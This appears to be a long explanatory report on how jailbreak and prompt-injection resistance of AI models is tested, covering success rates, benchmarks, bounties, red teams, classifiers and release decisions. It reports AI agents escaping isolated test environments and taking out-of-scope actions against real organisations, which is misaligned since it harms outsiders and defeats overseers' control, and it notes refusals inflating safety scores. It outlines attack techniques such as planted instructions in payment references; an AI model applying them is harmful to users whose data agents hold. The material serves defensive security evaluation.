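Whether the models meet a 5 percent limit depends on which attacks are counted and how many judges must agree. With tree search and persuasion pooled, the rates are 2.7 percent for Fable 5, 5.8 percent for Opus 4.8 and 8.2 percent for Fable 5.1, so only Fable 5 passes. Under tree search alone, Fable 5 slightly exceeds the limit. If all five judges had to agree, all three models would pass, with rates of 0.8, 1.4 and 4.1 percent respectively. Each model did far worse than its average on some subjects. The pooled rate reached 45.6 percent for psychological manipulation on Fable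 5.1, 26.7 percent for phishing and ransomware on Opus 4.8, and 21.7 percent for misinformation on Fable 5.

Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from giving empty replies, which it did in 44 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that each model did answer, tree search succeeded about equally often, 9.7 and 10.1 percent of the time. Franco therefore attributes Fable 5's better result under tree search largely to more frequent refusals. An empty reply still defeats the attacker, so Fable 5's lower success rate across all attempts is the relevant figure for security. But the study sent no harmless requests, so it did not measure how much ordinary use such caution would block.

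Longer conversations can raise the rate much further. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, which makes testing software, attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3 percent to 78.5 percent over several turns. Whether the model met a 5 percent limit would therefore depend on whether the test let the attacker reply.

#### Measuring the cost of an attack

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI also estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked for over 75 percent of the harmful requests in a single domain. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks and wrote software that recombines them. They then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts to look for universal jailbreaks.

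Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every domain, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Franco's results for Fable 5 are compatible with this. An attacker who tailors a prompt to each request can succeed on one request in twenty without finding a method that works on most of them. The lack of a universal jailbreak is an obstacle for someone who needs answers to a long series of questions, but it may not matter to someone who needs only one answer.

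The dollar amounts are for an attacker with FAR.AI's software and little skill. The researchers note that an expert who learns from each result could do much better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. They also kept some attacks out of the test. The $14,000 figure therefore applies to only one search method, and a better one could cost less.

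### Prompt injection in agents

An agent's resistance to prompt injection varies with the setting. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic published in February 2026. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

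Those last two percentages correspond exactly to 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in the same kind of test for a later model. If this test also used 14, the estimate is very imprecise. For a random sample of 14 scenarios, 8 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29 to 82 percent. That whole range is far above 5 percent, so the uncertainty doesn't change the verdict on Opus 4.6, but it could change the verdict on a model with one or two failures.

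#### A shared set of attacks

Anthropic has since retired the ART benchmark, the source of the 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5, because its models scored near the maximum. It now uses the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI. Participants in a competition attacked models in 28 scenarios that involved coding, computer use and other tools, and the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. The participants had adapted these attacks to their targets, but the benchmark tests later models with a fixed set.

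Anthropic reports these chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9 |

Only Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would meet a 5 percent limit at 15 attempts. With a single attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol would also meet it, at 3.1 percent. The comparison between companies is not quite even, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some. If anything, this should have helped the competitors. Anthropic does not consider its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro comparable, because participants in the competition had developed attacks against that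 model.

Small differences in this table are hard to interpret because each average covers only 28 scenarios. A single scenario in which attacks always succeed adds 3.6 points to the average, slightly more than the 3.5-point difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. That improvement could be spread over many scenarios or come mostly from one.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results on a newer version of the benchmark with 1,810 attacks. The success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate on the older set was 20.0 percent, so the newer attacks are probably harder to resist, although the two companies may also have tested Sol with different settings. If the newer set raised Astra's rate in the same proportion as Sol's, Astra's rate on the older set would be about 6 percent. That would be well below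 Sol's rate but still above both the 5 percent limit and Opus 5's rate.

According to VentureBeat, Google's publications on Gemini 3 report improvements over earlier models but no absolute attack success rates, so readers cannot use them to place Google's models on this scale.

#### Attacks tuned to the test

Anthropic also ran adaptive tests on Opus 5. It tested coding and computer use with Gray Swan's Shade, with 200 attempts per scenario, and browsing with attacks by professional red teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The safeguards are probes that look for planted instructions in what the agent reads. For the browser test, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. All figures below are with extended thinking.

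| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Fewer than 5 percent of attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in every setting. The share of scenarios in which any attack succeeded was within the 5 percent limit only in the browser with safeguards on. In coding, attackers with 200 tries succeeded in 10 percent of scenarios with safeguards and 33 percent without. The browser result of 0 out of 129 scenarios is strong enough to support a claim that the limit is met, since it puts the true share of vulnerable scenarios below about 2.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. This assumes that the scenarios resemble real use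 and that attackers are limited to ten tries.

An average can make a weakness look smaller, as in the computer-use row. Without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempted attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario where the attacker's success rate was 7 or 8 percent.

Anthropic argues that these tests are harsher than reality, because real attackers don't know the exact set-up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who targets one company. But Anthropic also points out that a single text on a public page can reach every agent that reads it. An attacker who plants such a text gets many attempts without visibly repeating them. At the invented bank, a stranger could send the same payment reference to 200 customers, and each customer's agent would see it only once.

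In the coding test, Shade used attacks it had tuned on earlier models, so an attacker who tuned them on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

A model's rank in one setting does not reliably predict its rank in another. On the shared benchmark, the attack success rate was 2.6 percent for Mythos 5 and 2.0 percent for Opus 5. In the browser test without safeguards, it was 29.7 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.7 percent for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of the three on the benchmark but the lowest in the browser test, at 0.93 percent. A company that plans to release a browser agent should test it in a browser.

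A model's resistance to planted instructions is also separate from its willingness to refuse a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. In tests of malicious requests to agents, however, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

### Regressions and overfitting

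Automated tests are most useful for comparing one version of a system with the next, because they cost little to repeat and a fixed set of attacks tests both versions in the same way. The comparison can expose unexpected changes. In Franco's study, the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.42 percent of requests against Fable 5 to 7.63 percent against its successor, Fable 5.1. Over the same update, the success rate of tree search on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent. The newer version was therefore safer on one risk but not on several others.

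However, Franco had to use a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the attacker changed along with the target. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the rates for all kinds of attack about equally, which did not happen. This argument is only partly convincing, because better writing may help most when the attacker gets a single message. Franco accepts that the size of the difference is uncertain but stands by its direction. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference came from the change of attacker. A team that wants to detect regressions should keep its old attacker as well as its old prompts, and run both versions of the target against each new attacker it adopts.

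The same repetition makes automated tests easy to overfit. A system can learn to pass the test without becoming equally resistant to other attacks. The risk is greatest when a developer trains on the attacks it later uses for measurement. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, and used it both to find weaknesses and to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. It continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own GPT-Red test of planted instructions, the attack success rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent for Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The different numbers of attempts may explain part of this gap, but Astra would also show such a gap if it had learned to resist GPT-Red in particular.

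OpenAI took precautions against this in its jailbreak tests. It made half of the prompts in its static sets with an attacker that had produced none of the training data. In a separate adaptive test, attackers hold multi-turn conversations with the model, which passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI says these attackers are also quite different from those it used in training. Astra did better than earlier models in both tests. Held-out attackers like these give much better evidence of general resistance than familiar ones, though one company's attackers may still share patterns that an outsider's would not.

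Benchmarks become less useful over time, even if nobody trains on them directly. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored near the maximum, as Anthropic did with ART. Developers can still use such a test to check whether an update has broken something, but not to tell which of two good models is better or to detect a new kind of attack. Sol's result rose from 20 to 27 percent after Gray Swan added a few months of newer attacks, which suggests that a favourable result can quickly go out of date. A bank relying on a supplier's figure from the spring would have to ask which attacks the test included.

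### Isolating the test environment

Testers who give an agent tools also have to make sure that it cannot do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases it found, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

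The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on during a test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

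These were capability tests, meant to find out how well the models could hack. Nobody was trying to jailbreak them or plant instructions, and Anthropic's models and the one at the Institute ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The incidents therefore don't give an attack success rate for a released product. They matter for adversarial testing because a red team also runs agents with real tools and tries to make them misbehave.

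The network itself has to block outside access, because telling the model that it is in a simulation does not isolate it. Somebody should check the block before each run by trying to reach an outside address. Searching the logs afterwards is too slow to prevent harm. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and still missed the January incident, which came to light only in August. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for its most capable models and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run. The invented bank needs a modest version of the same precautions. Its test copy contains only invented customers, but its message tool could still send e-mail to real addresses, so before the first attack the bank should route every message to its own mailbox.

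## Tests by people: expert teams, bounties and competitions

Software can send thousands of attacks overnight, but people must first decide which outcomes would be harmful. Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, suspected that newer language models had become persuasive enough to defraud people. Benchmarks measure harms that someone has already defined, so the team built a prototype scammer to explore this risk. It jailbroke a model, told it about persuasion tactics and connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* to argue that benchmarks cannot replace red teaming.

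People also bring knowledge that automatic judges lack. Microsoft's team found language models good enough to recognise hate speech or sexual content, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so it asked specialists to assess answers in such fields. The team has also played users who had lost a loved one or talked of harming themselves. People must judge whether a chatbot's reply would make such a user feel worse, because checking it against a word list is not enough. The team was writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine that give examples of acceptable and risky replies and sort the possible harms by severity.

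Human testers also use a lot of software. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that rewrites prompts, runs automated attacks and scores the replies, while people choose the goals and judge the difficult cases. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), testers at the UK AI Security Institute use their own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that has refused a dangerous request, until it complies.

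### Who tests and what access they get

An in-house team can start testing earliest and ask the engineers how the product works. Microsoft's team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or nearly two operations a month. The team only looks for risks, and the product teams have to fix them.

Contracted experts supply skills that an AI developer lacks. Gray Swan, for example, runs public contests and also private ones for AI developers. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the firm vets participants in the private contests, has them sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes gives them models without safeguards.

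Government institutes can get unusually deep access. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested how well GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent resisted biological misuse. CyberScoop, a news site, reports that OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. With such access, testers can find out which safeguard stopped an attack and then focus on it.

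CAISI, the Institute's American counterpart, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, and that the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

A bounty pays for results rather than time. Participants usually have about the same access to the system as a customer, and work on it when they like over several weeks. An open competition admits almost anyone and lasts from a few days to about a month. In an early example, in August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, took turns attacking chatbots from several companies. Bounties and competitions attract more varied attackers than a company could hire, but most participants have less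 access and less time than a government institute.

### Microsoft's case for testing whole systems

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every attack under five headings: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and its impact. For the invented bank's second goal, the system is the customer-service agent and the actor is a stranger with a few cents to spend. The technique is a hidden instruction in a payment reference, the weakness is a message tool that accepts any address, and the impact is the loss of a customer's data. A developer who reads only "prompt injection succeeded" might retrain the model without fixing the tool listed as the weakness.

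The actor can also be an ordinary, well-meaning user. In one operation, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, then labelled 50 images per prompt by hand to look for stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user encounters it by accident than when an attacker has worked to extract it. Attack success rates do not count these accidental failures because they involve no attack.

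The team plans an operation by working backwards from the possible impact, which requires knowing what the model can do. For example, if a small model cannot read a certain encoding, testing it with instructions in that encoding would waste time. The team also found that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family generally followed instructions better, which makes them more useful but possibly easier to jailbreak.

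Simple attacks often worked as well as methods that calculate an attack from a model's internals. One model that accepted text and images usually refused illegal requests in text, but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image.

Products combine a model with filters, databases and other software, so a jailbreak that works on the model alone may fail against the product. A product can also have weaknesses that the model alone does not. In a video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that could let an attacker upload a specially made file and possibly reach internal resources. The flaw was in ordinary software, so jailbreak prompts would not have exposed it. In another operation, the testers used prompt injections to discover a system's internal functions and produce a script that called them. They then ran the script to extract private data, the most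 damaging step and one that a test of the model's replies alone would have missed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect this work ever to be complete. Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models in repeated rounds, aiming to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

#### The External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance to get more help from outside, arguing that no internal team can match the range of languages, regions and specialist subjects that testing now requires (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). It has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists to take part in its tests.

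The University of Washington's share was $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). If every lab received the same, the total would be $450,000. The labs can spend the money as they like and do not have to test Microsoft's products. This protects their independence but means that only the specialist network is sure to add people to tests before a release.

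### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

In early 2025, Anthropic published three tests of a safeguard it calls constitutional classifiers. These are language models trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One checks the user's input, and another reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report an automated test and a bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's web post about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds the results of a public challenge.

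| | Automated test | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Improved version | Early, very strict prototype | Version trained with the new technique |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 10,000 generated prompts | 183 active participants | 339 participants |
| Effort | Not measured in hours | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
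| Result | 4.4% of prompts succeeded | Nobody answered all ten questions with one jailbreak | Four entrants passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

In the automated test, 86 percent of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers. The rate was high partly because the researchers had removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. Adding the classifiers cut the rate to 4.4 percent and required 23.7 percent more computation. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

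Anthropic's bounty tested a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too many for a practical release. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, organised the programme. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, explained the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total, but none of the reports contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, the best participant got answers to only six questions across all submissions.

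Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it looked harmless, while others produced very long answers that scored points through volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the judge, rather than the safeguard, was the weakest part of the test.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count this report against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. In a release decision, however, the error would have counted as a failure of the target system, so it supports Microsoft's case for testing the whole product.

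The public challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

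#### Why a low rate and a universal jailbreak can coexist

An attack success rate averages over many methods, so it doesn't show whether there is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question. Suppose testers try 200 methods on ten questions each, for 2,000 attempts. If one method works on every question and the other 199 always fail, the success rate is only 0.5 percent, but an attacker who knows that method can get an answer to all ten questions. If instead 100 methods work on one question each and the rest always fail, the rate is 5 percent, but none of them is a universal jailbreak.

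In Anthropic's automated test, no single method of altering the prompts got the system to answer all ten questions, but the test covered only the methods on its list. Participants in the challenge could invent new methods and adapt them to the system's replies, and one team found a combination that worked throughout the challenge.

Prompts written by people can also have very different success rates from generated ones. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the bounty prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and only 14 percent succeeded, compared with 86 percent of the generated prompts. The model versions and success criteria differed somewhat. But even a model without safety training gave satisfactory answers to only 16 percent of the bounty prompts, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers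 on, the success rate for bounty prompts was 0.5 percent. Comparing that with the 4.4 percent from the automated test would be a poor way to judge which set of classifiers was better.

#### How much a failed search proves

Testers found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of the bounty and one in about 3,700 hours of the challenge. Similar rates of discovery could have produced both results. If people found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour bounty would still have a 44 percent chance of finding none. By the rule of three, used earlier for questions without a failure, finding none in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about one per 1,000 hours. A developer who announces that testers found nothing gives readers almost no evidence unless the announcement also states how long they looked.

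Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, which they calibrated with participants' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The calculation also treats all hours alike, although an experienced attacker may achieve much more in an hour than a beginner. Bounty participants could earn their money by getting half the full detail, so they had little reason to perfect an attack, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger ones.

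Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and block new methods. But a real attacker may have longer than a week and more at stake than $20,000.

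Anthropic has since built a cheaper successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that HackerOne's testers, the British and American institutes and FAR.AI all attacked versions of the new system, and that nobody obtained fully detailed answers to all eight questions in over 1,700 hours of attacks. By hours alone, this is weaker evidence than the first bounty provided. But the new system refuses only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so the result applies to a system customers could use.

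### Expert hours as a second measure

The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The existence of a universal jailbreak therefore no longer separates good safeguards from bad ones. The Institute also measures how long an expert needs to find one. This measure is closer to Microsoft's aim of making attacks expensive, and it does not depend on how many ineffective attack methods a test includes.

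The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and over 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The expert used a publicly known method on the first system but needed a new method for the second. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

Progress has been uneven, because companies put most of their effort into a few subjects. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the Institute's red team said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A bank choosing a model should therefore ask for the time on fraud requests, because the time on biology would be of very little use to it.

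The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version. The six hours cannot be compared directly with the earlier seven because the subject and the safeguards were different.

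The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some of them within hours. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's automated search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had blocked the specific attacks the Institute reported, and FAR.AI was imitating an attacker with little skill.

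A figure for expert hours often rests on one team's work on one system, so a lucky idea can change it a great deal. It also depends on whether the testers count the time they spent building their tools. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the Institute introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique may take months to develop but only minutes to use. Expert hours also measure only the first attacker's effort, since others can copy a published jailbreak.

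### Competitions on AI agents

Almost 2,000 people took part in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, making an average of about 900 attempts each, of which about 31 succeeded. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers hid the names of the models, added new goals each week and offered $171,800 in prizes. An automatic judge made the first decision on each attack, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American institutes.

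Participants found attacks that worked far beyond their original targets. One template, sent as a single message, succeeded on 58 percent of the forbidden behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that worked on more resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. A company can therefore use these attacks to test a product that was not in the competition.

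The competition produced 62,000 successful attempts, which the UK AI Security Institute has described as vulnerabilities. Some participants reused the same template against many goals, so these were not all separate vulnerabilities. The prize rules encouraged this reuse by rewarding the total number of successes, as well as speed and being first.

For the same reason, the success rates do not predict how often attacks on a released product will succeed. The participants were volunteers who chose their targets with prizes in mind, and real attackers have other goals. Timing can also distort comparisons between models. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition, after participants had practised for weeks, and warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

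Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on October 20, 2026, with a competition on prompt injection. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until November 2. The attacks take place in simulated environments that Gray Swan and outside testers first try to escape themselves. Participants must supervise the agents they test, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

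Finding able participants has become harder. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, clever attackers could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and the firm's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has responded by adding beginners' challenges and training certificates.

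A smaller pool of skilled attackers makes results harder to compare over time. If the success rate falls from one contest to the next, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have stayed away. Organisers could tell which happened by including an older model in each new contest. If attackers broke the old model as quickly as before, a lower success rate on the new models would be good evidence that the models had improved.

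### The strain on testers

People who try to extract harmful content have to read the system's output. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material, and say that employers should let them step away when they need to and provide mental health support. Participants in a bounty or competition often work alone and may have no employer, so the organisers would have to offer these protections.

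Distress can also affect the results, because if a tester avoids the worst subjects, the gap in coverage won't show up in the success rate. Automatic judges can reduce testers' exposure to disturbing material by classifying the obvious cases of hate speech or sexual content. People will still need to read the ambiguous and most serious answers, so a team should split that work among several people and record any subjects that testers decline.

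## How test results have fed into release decisions

The invented bank's agent sent account data to an outside address in two of 40 scenarios, and somebody now has to decide what happens to the launch. That person has more options than yes or no:

| Decision | What it would mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Release | Launch the agent as tested, because the results meet the gate |
| Release with added safeguards | Limit the message tool to registered addresses, retest and launch |
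| Restrict to vetted users | Give the full agent only to trained staff, and customers a version that cannot send messages |
| Release in stages | Start with 500 customers and add more if the logs show no thefts |
| Delay | Postpone the launch until engineers have repaired the tool and testers have attacked it again |
| Accept the risk in writing | Launch with the known weakness, after a named manager has signed a statement of the reasons |

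Developers often combine several of these options. The last differs from a plain release because it leaves a record of who knew about the weakness and why they thought it was acceptable.

At Anthropic, specialists write up the test results and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the new model changes the company's published assessment of catastrophic risk, as Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Outside testers' findings also contribute to the launch decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body gives approval only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Meta wrote in its February 2025 framework that it would not release a model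 it rated as high risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. None of these four policies sets a maximum attack success rate for a model, although OpenAI's staff can choose one for a particular safeguard.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model in two forms

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations that defend important software. It said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". Two months later it decided that it had them, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch on June 9.

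Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block them. The safeguards cover hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model, and the development of leading AI models. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the app tells the user. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they arrange for another model to answer.

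Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. It planned to give selected biologists a version with only the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted, so that neither group would get more access than its work required. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to help detect new attacks. It staged the release to subscribers because it expected more demand than its computers could handle, not because of the test results.

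#### What the testers found

Most of the tests before the launch concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or building ransomware, that its earlier models could usually complete. If testers could not get the new model to complete a task, its safeguards were therefore a likelier reason than a lack of ability.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
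|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions within hours, later some steps of longer attacks |
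| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Five days to adapt an earlier method, about five on another | A working attack on the Firefox browser and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | About 5% of short, simple tasks completed |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card shows that participants attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5 as readers of the announcement would naturally assume. The result is still relevant to Fable 5 because the second-stage classifier was the same and Anthropic had trained the probe on the same data, but the target system was different. Participants also could not automate their attacks extensively or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and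 real attackers can do both.

Even for the system that people did attack, 1,000 hours is a fairly short search. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in that time is compatible with a rate as high as about one per 330 hours. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, which used older safeguards, participants needed about 3,700 hours to find one. The private bounty tested the right model, but Anthropic acknowledges that strict checks on participants and the short duration limited the number of attempts.

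Anthropic said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Whether they did depends on what counts as a break. Within hours, the Institute's testers got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get a complete one. Anthropic gives more weight to complete attacks because it believes long tasks carried out by agents are what would allow widespread abuse. That is reasonable for cybercrime, but a good answer to one question might be all that someone building a biological weapon still needs.

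The Institute was still testing and modifying its attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned that the hours it had needed do not measure how strong the safeguards are, because its testers had little time and were adapting their methods to a new kind of task. Anthropic chose to release the model and improve the safeguards afterwards rather than delay the launch until the Institute finished.

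#### Two figures of about five percent

Anthropic tuned the filters to block too much rather than too little. It reported that they passed requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This fallback rate measures how often the safeguards interrupt people, most of whom mean no harm. It is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, which measures how often an attacker gets past the safeguards. SC Media gives the automated attacker's success rate as 5.4 percent for Fable 5 and 56.6 percent for Opus 4.8.

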